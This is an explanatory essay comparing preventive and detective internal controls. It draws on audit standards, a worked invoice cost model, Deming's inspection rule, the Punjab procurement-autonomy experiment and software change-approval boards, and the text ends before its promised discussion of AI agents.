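# Why organizations often catch errors afterward instead of blocking them in advance, and whether AI agents will be handled the same way

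## What are preventive, detective and compensating controls, and how much do organizations use each?

Internal control is the set of checks and routines an organization uses to keep its money, records and operations in order, such as passwords, a second signature on large payments, or a monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement. Accountants and auditors have written most of the theory, but hospitals, software companies and benefit offices also have to decide whether to stop bad actions before they happen or let actions through and look for the bad ones later. Organizations now face the same choice with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person choosing each one.

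No set of checks gives certainty. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, writes the internal control rules for federal agencies, known as the Green Book. The current edition, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), sets a goal of "reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance", because people make mistakes, managers override the checks and employees sometimes collude. Every organization therefore has some errors and must decide at what point to spend effort on them.

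### One invoice, four controls

Suppose a company orders office chairs and receives an invoice for $8,000. The supplier may have billed for chairs that never arrived, a clerk may type $80,000 into the payment system, or the invoice may be a forgery with a fraudster's bank details.

The company can require a manager to compare the invoice with the order and approve it before paying it. This is a preventive control, a check that can stop an action before it takes effect. It is also an advance approval, because a person has to agree first. A preventive control can also be an automated check, such as a payment system that refuses every invoice whose amount differs from the purchase order. Either kind can hold up good invoices along with bad ones.

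Alternatively, the company can pay invoices as they come in and have an accountant check all the payments at the end of the month. This later review is a detective control, a check that finds a bad action after it has taken effect. If the accountant finds the $80,000 payment, the company still needs a corrective control to get the money back. A corrective control is a step that repairs, reverses or limits the damage once somebody has found the bad action. Here, the company could claim a refund from the supplier or ask the bank to recall the transfer.

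In a smaller company, one clerk might enter the invoices, send the payments and keep the books. The usual protection against a dishonest clerk is segregation of duties, which means splitting a task so that no one person can both carry out and conceal a wrongful transaction. A single clerk has nobody to split the task with, so the owner takes the bank statements home every month and checks each payee herself. Her review is a compensating control, a substitute for a normal control that is missing or too costly, meant to reduce the risk to a similar level. Whether it does so depends a good deal on how closely she reads the statements.

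GAO calls these controls "alternative control activities" and tells managers to design them where limited staffing or other factors make segregation of duties impractical. "Compensating" describes a control's purpose, so a compensating control can be either preventive or detective. The owner's review is detective because it happens after the money has been paid. If she co-signed each payment instead, her signature would be both compensating and preventive.

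### The official definitions

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, defines preventive controls as those meant to keep errors or fraud from occurring, and detective controls as those meant to find errors or fraud that have already occurred. Both definitions cover only errors and fraud that could lead to a misstatement in the financial statements.

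That restriction matters because if the accountant finds the $80,000 payment before the company closes its books, the accounts will be correct even if the supplier has disappeared with the money. PCAOB defines a material weakness as a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will neither prevent nor detect a material misstatement in time. A company could therefore, in principle, satisfy its auditor with a lot of detection and little blocking, provided the detection comes early enough.

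COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint initiative of five private-sector bodies, and many companies and governments build on its work. Its framework also includes a deadline. A detective control discovers an unintended event after the initial processing but "before the ultimate objective has concluded". By that definition, discovering an error two years after the accounts closed would probably not count.

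The 2014 edition of GAO's Green Book similarly described a detective control as one that discovers an agency is off course before the operation has ended and corrects it. Under the simpler 2025 definitions, a preventive control avoids an unintended event or result before it occurs, and a detective control discovers it and corrects it in good time after it occurs. GAO adds that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how promptly the correction follows.

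So GAO treats correction as part of detection, while others separate the two. The glossary of a McGraw Hill auditing textbook defines a corrective control as one that remedies problems found by detective controls. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Strengthening New Jersey Agencies* (2026) treats corrective controls as a third type, with policy updates, follow-up monitoring and staff training as its examples. These repair the process and may well prevent the next wrong payment, but retraining the clerk doesn't recover the $80,000. GAO counts both repairing the process and undoing the harm as corrective action, and it lists recovering payments and assets among the responses to fraud. Recovery is the part that shows how much harm an organization undoes afterward.

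### The same tool on either side of the line

According to GAO, preventive and detective controls differ mainly in timing, and its appendix of examples notes that organizations can often use the same activity as either one. One such activity is data matching, which compares one set of records with another. A benefits office might check its applicants against another agency's database before paying anyone, and hold back claims that conflict with it. If the office runs the same check a month after paying, using the same software, database and rule, it has to pursue people it has already paid.

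The same check can be preventive or detective, depending on which event it is timed against. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller illustrates its three types of control with a purchase from an outside vendor. A supervisor first approves the purchase, which is a preventive control. Before the payment goes out, accounting staff compare the purchase order, the invoice and the receiving records, which the Comptroller's office labels a detective control. That label fits relative to the purchase, because the agency has already ordered the goods and staff are looking for something that went wrong earlier. The comparison is also preventive relative to the payment, since it can stop money from leaving.

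Both labels are valid, but two organizations with identical procedures could report different shares of detective controls because they classify controls relative to different events. When the concern is harm, it makes sense to use the moment the action takes effect, such as when the money for an invoice leaves the account.

### Do organizations mostly rely on detection?

By number of controls, most do not. APQC, a US benchmarking organization, collects figures from companies on how they run their finance departments. One of its measures, which it explains in APQC's *Achieving the Right Mix of Preventive and Detective Controls* (2025), is the percentage of an organization's primary controls that are detective. APQC's *What are Internal Controls in Accounting?* gives results from nearly 500 organizations. On average, 38.2% of financial controls are detective. At the 25th percentile the share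 is 28.6%, and at the 75th it is about 50%. (APQC calls the middle figure an average, though its place between two percentiles suggests that it may be a median.)

If every control belongs to one type or the other, the average organization has about 1.6 preventive controls for each detective one. The claim that organizations generally catch errors afterward instead of blocking them is therefore too strong, at least for finance departments. But in roughly a quarter of these organizations, at least half of the financial controls are detective.

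An earlier round of the same benchmark gave similar results. *How Many of Your Primary Controls Are Preventive?* (2021), an article the National Society of Accountants for Cooperatives reprinted from an accountancy newsletter, reports APQC data from more than 500 companies. In that data, 70% of controls were preventive at the 75th percentile and 45% at the 25th. This implies detective shares of 30% and 55%, compared with 28.6% and about 50% in the later round. These figures are not enough to establish a shift toward prevention, because they differ by only a few points and the two groups of companies may not be the same.

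APQC itself warns against treating the percentages as performance targets, since the right mix varies with an organization's industry, complexity and tolerance for risk. A more basic problem is that counting controls gives each one the same weight.

Whether a company relies mainly on detection can depend on whether we count controls, transactions or money. Suppose a company pays 1,000 invoices a month and has three controls over them. A manager must approve any invoice above $5,000, a director must also sign anything above $50,000, and an accountant reviews all payments at the end of the month. Only the last control is detective, so the company would report a detective share of 33%, a little below APQC's average. Suppose also that 950 of the invoices are under $5,000 and average $400, while the other 50 average $40,000. The monthly review is then the only check on 95% of the invoices, but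 those invoices account for only $380,000 of the $2.38 million paid, or about 16%.

This arrangement is reasonable, because the company blocks errors in advance where a single mistake would do the most harm and checks small payments afterward. But a company that did the reverse could have the same 33%.

The count also leaves out how well people perform each control. A manager who signs forty invoices in five minutes counts as one preventive control, the same as a manager who reads every line. The PCAOB distinguishes a badly designed control from a well-designed one that fails in operation, for instance because the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do it properly. It also requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works because they found no misstatements. APQC's percentages describe the controls organizations have set up, without testing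 whether they work. They also cover only finance, so they are a poor guide to what hospitals or software teams do.

### Does official guidance prefer prevention?

The PCAOB says effective internal control "often includes a combination" of preventive and detective controls, and it does not rank them in its definitions. In June 2026, the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller called preventive, detective and corrective controls equally important.

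The Green Book states the preference plainly, but the preference is new. GAO's 2014 edition defined preventive and detective controls and said managers might design both where a control served a significant purpose or where its failure would do significant damage. That passage did not rank one type above the other.

GAO introduced the change in a draft revision, also titled *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2024), which it released for public comment in June 2024. GAO explained that managers should consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient use of resources and are generally effective against fraud and improper payments. It cited pandemics, cyberattacks and the difficulty of running emergency assistance programs as background to the revision as a whole.

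Under the final text of May 2025, managers still consider preventive controls first and detective ones second, and may use both on the same risk. In "rare situations" where a preventive control would work better but the agency cannot put it in place, GAO says the agency should strengthen its detective controls and run them sooner. Federal executive agencies have had to follow this edition since fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, and other public bodies and nonprofits may adopt it.

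The 2025 revision introduced the preference for preventive controls. It applies only "where appropriate" and appears in the guidance on how to apply the standards. The binding principle requires managers to design controls that reduce risks to acceptable levels, and it does not mention prevention. GAO gives no figures to support the cost advantage it claims.

Accountants were debating whether preventive or detective controls were better long before GAO took a side. The debate was under way when companies were first applying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that made listed companies assess their own internal control, according to a first-hand account published by the National Society of Accountants for Cooperatives. One camp held that errors and fraud are bound to occur whatever a company does, so it should concentrate on finding and correcting them. The article, written nearly twenty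 years and many cyberattacks later, argues for putting the largest share of time and staff into prevention, because a break-in to a computer system can do deep and expensive damage before any alarm sounds. That argument is a good one for cyberattacks but weaker for a $400 invoice paid twice, where the supplier still has an account with the company and can credit the extra payment.

Organizations still use many detective controls partly as backup, because even careful prevention misses some errors. A detective control on the list therefore doesn't prove that anyone chose it over a preventive one. GAO expects both kinds where the risk is high.

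The 950 small invoices are reviewed later without being blocked first, so the review isn't a backup for a preventive control. The company could require a manager's approval for every one but has chosen not to, so GAO's explanation that agencies occasionally find prevention impossible doesn't fit either. APQC's comparison may help explain the choice. It says preventive controls often need more resources up front, while detective controls are typically easier to put in place but may take more human work and cost more in repairs later. This seems to conflict with GAO's claim that prevention is generally cheaper. Both can be right only if the cheaper type of control depends on the kind of action and the size of the loss.

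## When is it cheaper to catch a bad action afterward than to block it?

Catching errors afterward tends to be cheaper than blocking them when bad actions are rare, each one does limited damage, and the organization can recover much of the money. To show when this stops being true, the example below compares what each choice costs a company per invoice it pays. The figures are fictional, and changing them can reverse the answer.

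### What each choice costs

Suppose one invoice in 200 is bad, so the share of bad invoices, p, is 0.5%. Let L be the loss from each bad invoice, say $400. With no control, the company pays everything and loses on average

p × L = $2.00 per invoice.

No control can save more than that, so a check that costs over $2.00 per invoice loses money at this size of loss, even if it catches every bad invoice.

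Now suppose a manager has to approve each invoice before the company pays it. Her time costs $6 per invoice (c). She stops 90% of the bad ones (b), so the company still loses 20 cents per invoice on those she misses. She also makes the opposite mistake and stops 2% of the good invoices (f). Each of these false blocks costs $50 (e) in phone calls and late fees, which comes to about $1 when spread over all the invoices. The total is

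c + (1 − p) × f × e + p × (1 − b) × L = $7.20 per invoice.

The company would spend $7.20 to avoid losing $2. Even with a manager who never made a mistake, it would spend $6.

Alternatively, an accountant reviews the payments at the end of the month. Going through a list in one sitting is quick, so this costs only 50 cents per invoice (m). She finds 70% of the bad payments (d). For each one she finds, she spends $30 on correcting it (k) and recovers 60% of the money (r). Finding 70% and recovering 60% of that means the company gets back 42% of its losses and bears the other 58%. The total is

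m + p × [L × (1 − d × r) + d × k] = $1.77 per invoice.

The accountant finds fewer bad invoices than the manager and recovers little more than half the money on the ones she finds. Her review is still much cheaper, because 199 of every 200 invoices are good and the company spends 50 cents on each of them instead of $6. A correction costs $30, but the company pays for one only about once in 286 invoices.

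The company can also do both. The accountant then has only the manager's misses to find, about one invoice in 2,000, and the total is

c + m + (1 − p) × f × e + p × (1 − b) × [L × (1 − d × r) + d × k] = $7.62 per invoice.

So at a loss of $400, later review is the cheapest choice, and it beats doing nothing by only 23 cents or so.

### How the size of the loss leads to approval limits

If everything else stays the same and only the loss changes, the costs per invoice are as follows.

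| Loss from a bad invoice | No control | Detection only | Blocking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.50 | $0.90 | $7.05 | $7.53 |
| $400 | $2.00 | $1.77 | $7.20 | $7.62 |
| $2,000 | $10.00 | $6.41 | $8.00 | $8.09 |
| $10,000 | $50.00 | $29.61 | $12.00 | $10.41 |

Doing nothing is cheapest when the loss from a bad invoice is below about $288. The accountant has to review 286 invoices on average to find one bad one, which costs $143, and correcting it costs another $30. She recovers 60% of the loss, so the loss has to be about $288 for the recovered money to cover the total cost of $173.

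Detection alone is cheapest for losses from $288 to about $2,640, and combining it with blocking is cheapest above that. Blocking alone is never cheapest in this example, because losses large enough to justify a $6 approval also justify a 50-cent review of whatever gets past it.

The company doesn't know in advance which invoices are bad, but it knows the amount on each one. If paying a bad invoice means losing the whole amount, the company can turn these loss figures into an approval limit. It would pay invoices under $2,640 and review them later, and require a manager's signature above that.

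The limit depends heavily on how common bad invoices are. If only one in 400 were bad, the limit would rise to about $5,330. The company described earlier required a manager's approval above $5,000, which would be about right if its bad invoices were about that rare.

A second signature is worth requiring only on much larger invoices, because the manager has already removed most of the bad ones. Suppose a director's approval costs $12, and she too catches 90% of the bad invoices that reach her and wrongly stops 2% of the good ones. If one invoice in 200 is bad at the start, her signature pays for itself only on invoices above about $49,000. If she trusts the manager and catches only half of the remaining bad invoices, that threshold rises to about $87,000.

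These limits apply only if the company can recover some of its losses. If a fraudster has received the money and emptied the account, the company recovers nothing. The accountant's review then saves nothing and adds about 60 cents to the cost of each invoice. The company has to choose between blocking and doing nothing, and blocking is cheaper above about $1,550. So for a $2,000 invoice, the company should pay first and review later if it can usually get 60% back, but require approval if it can get nothing back. If it can recover 30%, detection alone is cheapest only between about $580 and $1,850.

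### Cushing's model of internal control

The director who trusts the manager's signature illustrates a problem that accounting researchers met when they began to model internal control mathematically. In *A mathematical approach to the analysis and design of internal control systems*, Cushing (1973) used reliability theory, which engineers developed to calculate how often a system of imperfect parts will fail. He published the work in *The Accounting Review* in January 1974. Vasarhelyi (1980) sets out its main formula in *A Taxonomization of Internal Controls and Errors for Audit Research*.

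Cushing's formula gives the probability that a record is free of a particular error after it has gone through a control. It adds the probabilities of three cases: the record was right and the control raised no alarm, the record was right and somebody recognized a false alarm as false, or the record was wrong and the control signaled the error and somebody corrected it. The sum is the record's reliability at that step, which is the starting value for the next control.

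With the manager's figures, 99.5% of records are right at the start. The control flags 90% of the wrong records, which staff always correct, and 2% of the right ones. If staff recognize every false alarm, 99.95% of records are right afterward. But if they wrongly "correct" half of the false alarms, only about 99.0% are right, fewer than with no control. Because good records far outnumber bad ones, even a low rate of false alarms can lead staff to introduce more errors than the control removes.

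For a system with several kinds of error, Cushing multiplied the reliabilities together, which is correct only if the errors, and the controls that catch them, are independent of one another. George Bodnar objected to this assumption in 1975. If a clerk and a manager are stealing together, the manager's approval catches nothing, whatever its usual catch rate. Two honest reviewers can also fail together if each assumes that the other has read the invoice. The invoice model relies on the same assumption when it combines blocking with detection, because it has the accountant finding 70% of the bad invoices that the manager missed. She may well find fewer, since those are probably the hard ones to detect.

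Vasarhelyi also pointed out that Cushing's approach does not distinguish between types of controls. Its formula treats a check before payment the same as a check after it, although money has to be recovered only when an error is caught after payment. The invoice model therefore needs a recovery share.

*An Integer Goal Programming Methodology for Multiple Objective Cost/benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1981) counted the costs of installing controls, performing them, searching for errors once there are signs of them, and correcting them. Robinson found that managers' goals of low cost and high effectiveness often conflict. He also showed that a company can't choose the best controls by looking at one cause of loss at a time, because one control may address several causes. For example, a manager who reads an invoice can notice a forged bank account, a typing error and a missing delivery, all for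 the same $6. Her approval would look too expensive if the company considered only its effect on forgeries.

A full calculation for a real company would be enormous. Vasarhelyi's short lists of business cycles, control objectives, departments, controls and irregularities gave 18,000 combinations. He concluded that a comprehensive formula was infeasible and that researchers should simplify by grouping controls and errors into classes. A company that sets its approval limit at a round $5,000 also simplifies, and may never have estimated any of the quantities in the model.

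### Deming's rule for inspecting everything or nothing

Factories have a similar choice with parts from a supplier. They can inspect the parts on arrival or send them straight to the production line and repair any products that turn out faulty. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, gives a rule for this choice in *Calidad, productividad y competitividad* (1989), the Spanish edition of his book *Out of the Crisis*.

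The rule compares the cost of inspecting one part with the cost of taking apart, repairing and retesting a finished product that contains a bad part. Dividing the first cost by the second gives the break-even share of bad parts. The factory should inspect every arriving part if the actual share is above break-even, and none if it is below.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two examples from Deming's book. A television maker paid 30 cents to test each integrated circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing every circuit would save money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, yet the company tested them all, wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 circuits. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while correcting a mistake later cost an average of $500. Its break-even error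 rate was 0.05% and its actual rate was 0.1%, so it was right to check every transaction.

It is cheapest to inspect either every part or none because each inspection costs the same and, on average, saves the same. If inspecting one part loses money, inspecting half of them loses half as much as inspecting all of them, so it is cheapest to inspect none. Likewise, at a loss of $400, the accountant's review saves about 23 cents per invoice, so reviewing a random half would give up half of the saving. A company gains by reviewing only some invoices when it can tell which ones are riskier or larger, as it does with an approval limit.

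Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests every finished product before shipping it, that a product with a bad part always fails that test, and that the factory can repair or replace what it finds. In the terms of the invoice model, detection finds everything and correction undoes all the harm, at a price. The choice is therefore only whether to add an early check to a perfect late one, rather than whether to block errors or do nothing. A company has a weaker case for skipping the early check than the television maker had if its later review misses 30% of the bad payments and it gets back only part of the money on the rest.

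The rule also works only if the supplier's quality is stable. Deming warned against choosing "no inspection" out of ignorance, and SPC for Excel similarly advises factories to keep inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process hasn't changed. Deming used the term "state of chaos" for quality that swings unpredictably above and below break-even, and for that case he suggested rules by Joyce Orsini. Under these rules, a factory inspects every part if a repair costs at least 1,000 times as much as an inspection, and no parts if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, the factory tests 200 parts from each delivery and inspects the rest only if any of the 200 are bad.

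Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology in manufacturing, compared the rule with several cases from industry. The companies' practice agreed with the rule, and full inspection saved money where the rule called for it. Deming had hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In several of the cases, companies tried to do this for a long time without success, and had to keep checking everything in advance indefinitely.

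### Why some guidance says detection costs more

Blocking costs more in the invoice example, but guidance for managers often says the opposite. *Preventative and Detective Controls*, a staff guide from SUNY New Paltz, a public university in New York State, says that preventive controls take a major effort to design and set up but need little spending after that. It describes detective controls as a continuous operating expense and "often costly, but necessary". GAO also considers prevention generally cheaper.

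These statements make sense for preventive controls built into a system, such as a payment program that rejects any invoice without a matching purchase order. Most of the cost comes at the beginning, and checking another thousand invoices then costs almost nothing. If a manager has to approve the invoices instead, she must read every one, and the company pays for her time on each.

Suppose the company replaces the manager with equally accurate software that costs $60,000 to build and 5 cents per invoice to run. The software saves $5.95 per invoice, so it pays for itself after about 10,000 invoices. A company that handles 1,000 invoices a month recovers the cost in less than a year, while one that handles 1,000 a year needs ten years and may reasonably keep the manager.

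The software also changes the choice between blocking and detection. If the company expects to use it for 36,000 invoices, building it costs $1.67 per invoice. Blocking then becomes cheaper than later review for losses above about $880, far below the $2,640 at which the manager's approval was worth adding. Once the company has built the software, it can't recover that money, so only the running costs matter. From then on, blocking is cheapest for losses from about $230 to about $2,430, blocking with later review is cheapest above that, and detection alone is not the cheapest choice for any size of loss.

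Nearly all of the software's remaining cost comes from false blocks. Running it costs 5 cents per invoice, while wrongly stopping 2% of the good invoices adds about $1 per invoice. A cruder program that stopped 10% of them would cost about $5 per invoice, which is most of what the manager cost. Automating a check therefore makes blocking cheap only if the software can tell good actions from bad ones fairly well. Software can easily check whether a purchase order number exists, but judging whether the company needed the chairs is much harder.

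Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, recommends that factories use simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices on the production line for parts that are almost never defective. He concedes that these may be less thorough than a proper inspection, but they check every part without delaying production or adding labor, so even a very low defect rate can justify them.

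Detective controls vary in the same way. Having an accountant read through payments is a continuous expense, as SUNY New Paltz describes, while a program that lists duplicate payments every night costs little to run. But somebody still has to investigate each item and ask the supplier to return the money, so automation removes less of the total cost of detection than of prevention. Both comparisons are right for their own cases, since the guidance seems to compare automated prevention with detection by people, while the invoice example began with a person doing both jobs.

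### What the model leaves out

The model treats the loss from a bad action as a known number. Baudin considers Deming's formula logically sound but says the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, said that no dollar value can be put on an unhappy customer and the future business lost. He guessed that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have decided against learning statistical quality control or would still have been studying the matter. A company that counts only the losses it can measure, or ignores losses that fall on outsiders, will set its approval limit too high.

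The average loss also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. The average would be $400 if every bad invoice cost $400, but also if 999 out of 1,000 cost $100 and the last cost $300,100. The model gives the same answer in both cases, but in the second, a company with 12,000 invoices a year would suffer the large loss about once in 17 years and might not survive it. Such a company could reasonably pay more for prevention than the average loss suggests, just as people buy fire insurance. The accountant's usual recovery share may not apply to the large loss either, because recovering $180,000 from a stranger is very different from recovering $60 from a regular supplier.

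Later review can also deter bad actions, which makes it more valuable than in the model, where the number of bad actions is fixed. An employee who expects the accountant to notice a false invoice may never submit it. Even if the accountant's review recovered nothing, it would cover its cost by preventing about 29% of the bad invoices with losses of $400, or 6% with losses of $2,000. Deterrence works on employees who might be caught cheating, but it doesn't prevent honest typing errors and probably does little to stop a fraudster abroad. Advance approval can deter people too, although a dishonest employee who knows the approval limit may split one large invoice into several small ones.

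Organizations can also learn from the errors they find, another benefit the model leaves out. SUNY New Paltz notes that detective controls help organizations modify other controls as well as recover assets. In Deming's experience, roughly 85% of trouble came from faults in the system, which only management could correct, and 15% from causes specific to a worker or machine, though he offered these percentages only as an indication. If he was anywhere near right, an accountant who finds the same supplier paid twice every month has probably found a fault in the system, and fixing it is worth more than the refund. It reduces the number of bad invoices, which makes all four choices cheaper and raises the limit at which approval is worthwhile. Organizations can learn the same thing from blocked invoices, provided somebody keeps a record of them instead of just sending them back.

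Finally, the company has to estimate how common bad actions are, and its own records can understate the rate. If 0.5% of payments are bad and an accountant finds 70% of them, she will report a rate of 0.35%. If the company uses her figure, it will set its approval limit at about $3,800 instead of $2,640.

A record with no errors is harder to interpret. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, by which the chance that the next delivery is bad after n good ones in a row is 1/(n + 2). The rule assumes that every possible error rate was equally likely before the first delivery. For invoices, 200 clean ones in a row give an estimated error rate of about 0.5% and an approval limit of $2,640, while 1,000 give a rate of about 0.1% and a limit of about $13,400.

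A low count of errors may also mean that few people are looking. Deming wrote about a company that reduced the number of defects it found by getting rid of eight of its ten inspectors, until customers began returning defective products with claims attached.

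## What do advance approvals cost in delay, money and motivation?

In the invoice example, a manager's approval cost $6 of her time and about $1 in false blocks. The real cost can be much higher, because suppliers who wait months for their money may charge more, and employees who spend their time on paperwork have less time to find a good price. A company won't see these costs in its accounts, because they are included in the prices it pays for supplies such as pens and paper. The best measurement of them comes from Pakistan, where a provincial government relaxed its approvals for some offices and kept them for others.

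### The Punjab procurement experiment

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that the researchers ran with the government of Punjab, a province of 110 million people. The World Bank, the International Growth Centre and the J-PAL Governance Initiative funded the experiment.

Every government office in Punjab has a procurement officer who buys what the office needs. If a teacher asks for pens, the officer usually collects three quotes and orders from the cheapest vendor. After the vendor delivers the pens, the officer takes the paperwork to the district branch of the Accountant General, an independent federal agency. The approver there issues a check for the vendor if he accepts the paperwork, and can demand more documents if he doesn't. This is an advance approval of the payment, but the vendor has already delivered the goods,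 so a slow approver keeps the vendor waiting for the money.

The researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 of them, in 26 districts, took part. One group carried on as before, one got more autonomy, one got bonuses for good value, and one got both. The experiment lasted two fiscal years, from mid-2014 to mid-2016, and the extra autonomy began in the second.

Officers given autonomy each received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, roughly a tenth of an average officer's budget, to spend without prior approval. Auditors still examined this spending after the year ended, under the same rules as any other spending. For everything else, the finance department sent officers and approvers a list of the documents approvers could lawfully demand. The researchers had also planned to make the government release budgets more regularly, but this proved impossible.

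The researchers judged the officers by the prices they paid, which varied widely. According to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the study, officers paid anything from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth 25. To make the prices comparable, the researchers used only 25 standard goods, such as printing paper and cleaning products, and had the officers record each item's details in an online system. They visited offices at random to check the records and found no false entries. After dropping the most extreme prices, they had 21,183 purchases to analyze.

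Giving officers autonomy lowered the prices they paid by about 9%. They bought the same kinds of goods in the same quantities, so the savings didn't come from choosing worse goods. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, which could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that the savings from autonomy in this fairly small group of offices could have paid for 75 hospital beds or for running five schools.

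In the invoice example, a 9% effect would add $180 to the price of $2,000 of supplies, while the manager's time cost $6. Suppose an approval adds that much to the price and stops 90% of bad invoices. Even if the company could recover nothing later, the approval would be worthwhile only if more than a tenth of all invoices were bad, compared with one in 200 in the example.

### Why approval made goods more expensive

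In the invoice model, the manager makes mistakes but shares the company's interests. Bandiera and colleagues treat the approver as a second employee with interests of his own, who may want a bribe or may just be lazy. Either way, his power over officers comes mainly from his ability to delay payment, which he has only because they need his approval.

The researchers illustrate this with a simple model in which the lowest price a vendor would accept is 100. In the table, a "good" officer or approver acts in the taxpayer's interest, and a "bad" one is corrupt or lazy. They chose the prices for illustration and did not estimate them from the data.

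| | No approver | Good approver | Bad approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

A good approver lowers the price a bad officer pays from 123 to 113, which is the usual reason for having an approver. But a bad approver raises the price a good officer pays from 100 to 135. If both are bad, the price is higher than the 123 a bad officer pays alone, because both want a share.

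With these prices, if half the officers and half the approvers are bad, the average price is 121.5 with approval and 111.5 without. Approval lowers the average only if fewer than one approver in six is bad. If approvers are no better than the officers they check, approval raises the expected price. This is a real possibility because, as the researchers point out, the two groups usually come from the same culture and face the same temptations.

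To test this, the researchers estimated which approvers were bad by measuring the share of purchases that each district branch approved in June of the first year, before autonomy began. Offices in Punjab lose any money they haven't spent by the end of June, so an approver who holds up payments all year has to let many through in that last month.

Autonomy had no effect on prices where approvers left less than 22% of purchases until June. Where they left more, autonomy lowered prices by about 13% on average. The paper gives the largest effect as 20% in its introduction and 15% in its conclusion. Bonuses, by contrast, lowered prices by about 6% where approvers were prompt and had no effect where approvers left more than 48% of purchases until June.

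This split deserves less confidence than the overall 9%. The researchers hadn't planned it and thought of it only while discussing the experiment with participants. They also chose the 22% and 48% cutoffs by looking at where the effects became statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate the difference. But the delays did change as the explanation predicts. Autonomy reduced very long delays only in districts with slow approvers, where purchases from July and August became much less likely to wait until the following June.

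Lower prices in return for prompt payment are unlikely to explain the savings on their own, because the cash covered only about 10% of an average budget. For prompt payment alone to save 8.5% of the whole budget, 100,000 rupees in cash would have to buy what had previously cost 185,000. Even if vendors had been waiting six months to be paid, they would have to have been charging interest of 242% a year, far above market rates.

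Much of the saving seems to have come from how officers spent their time. Officers with autonomy reported spending 16% more time on procurement, but less of it negotiating with approvers. They also cared less about whether a vendor could give them credit or help them get a payment approved, so they could focus more on what the vendor was selling. The researchers roughly estimate that the extra time accounts for 62% of the price reduction under slow approvers.

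Approval may also have led officers to focus too much on paperwork and too little on price. When the researchers asked what would hurt an officer's career, officers named incomplete documents as a severe problem much more often than overpaying. An officer with three quotes and a complete file could feel safe overpaying, for example by buying pens for 115 rupees.

### What the experiment leaves open

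Every office with autonomy received both the cash and the document list, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. This matters because a government could publish such a list without letting anyone spend money without prior approval. The interest calculation suggests that faster payment from the cash wasn't enough by itself, but the cash may have helped in other ways, for instance by letting officers buy from shops that won't wait for a government check.

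The experiment also doesn't show what would happen without any control. Auditors examined every group's spending after the year ended, so nobody knows how much the audits helped keep officers honest. Bandiera and colleagues suggest that later audits are harder to corrupt, because an officer has less reason to bribe someone who can't block the purchase. He might still bribe an auditor to ignore a theft, but he would have no reason to if he had done nothing wrong.

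The researchers also ask why governments keep strict rules that cost so much. Governments may fear scandal, since one spectacular theft can do more political damage than thousands of slightly overpriced pens. The researchers calculate that scandals would have to cost more than 10 million rupees (about $100,000) to justify the rules for the offices they studied. Autonomy didn't make very high prices more common, and if anything the highest prices fell too. But the researchers had already removed the top and bottom 1% of prices, mostly because officers had mistyped the number of units, so the analysis might miss a theft that happens once in several thousand purchases.

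Standard goods are also easy to check afterward. Anyone can look up the price of printing paper a year later, but an auditor can't easily tell what a custom piece of laboratory equipment should have cost. And the officers in the study took their jobs under the old rules. The researchers acknowledge that, over a longer period, greater freedom to spend might attract dishonest people.

The results don't show that advance approval always fails. Where approvers were prompt, removing some of it made no measurable difference to prices, although the approvers still had to be paid. Evidence from other countries is mixed. Bandiera and colleagues cite a cross-country comparison by Bosio and others, which found that laws constraining procurement worked in most low-income countries and did harm in richer ones. The Punjab results might have led one to expect the reverse, which is a good reason not to apply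 the 9% to a company in Ohio.

### Purchasing cards

Many organizations give employees purchasing cards, also called procurement cards, which are much like the Punjab officers' cash. An employee uses the card to buy small items directly, without a purchase order. Someone then reviews the monthly statement and asks about anything odd. Qatar University lists this review as an example of a detective control.

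Buying a $60 printer cartridge can require an employee to fill in a request, a manager to approve it, a buyer to send the order and an accountant to match the invoice. At the error rate in the invoice example, bad purchases would cost the company at most 30 cents per cartridge on average, while the manager's approval alone costs $6.

Even a 50-cent review of the statements costs more than the 30 cents at stake, so it is worthwhile mainly because it deters employees from buying things for themselves.

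A card can include preventive controls too. For example, the company can have the bank refuse any purchase above $500 or from a jeweler. These automated checks limit how much an employee can lose or steal before the next statement arrives, and they cost almost nothing per purchase. The savings from switching to cards depend mostly on how long the company's purchase orders take, which it can measure by timing a few dozen.

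### Approval boards for software changes

A faulty software update can stop a bank's customers from making payments, so many organizations require a change advisory board to approve important changes before release. The board's members come from outside the team that wrote the software.

The best-known evidence against these boards is in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people who work in or with software. Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA is a research team at Google Cloud, which sells computing services of the kind the report recommends, and the survey also had sponsors.

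Teams in that group typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of their changes caused problems that somebody had to fix, compared with at most 15% in the other groups. But DORA sorts teams by speed as well as reliability, so a board that slowed a team down could push it into the lowest group even if it prevented some failures. The figure of 2.6 is therefore weak evidence about whether boards catch errors.

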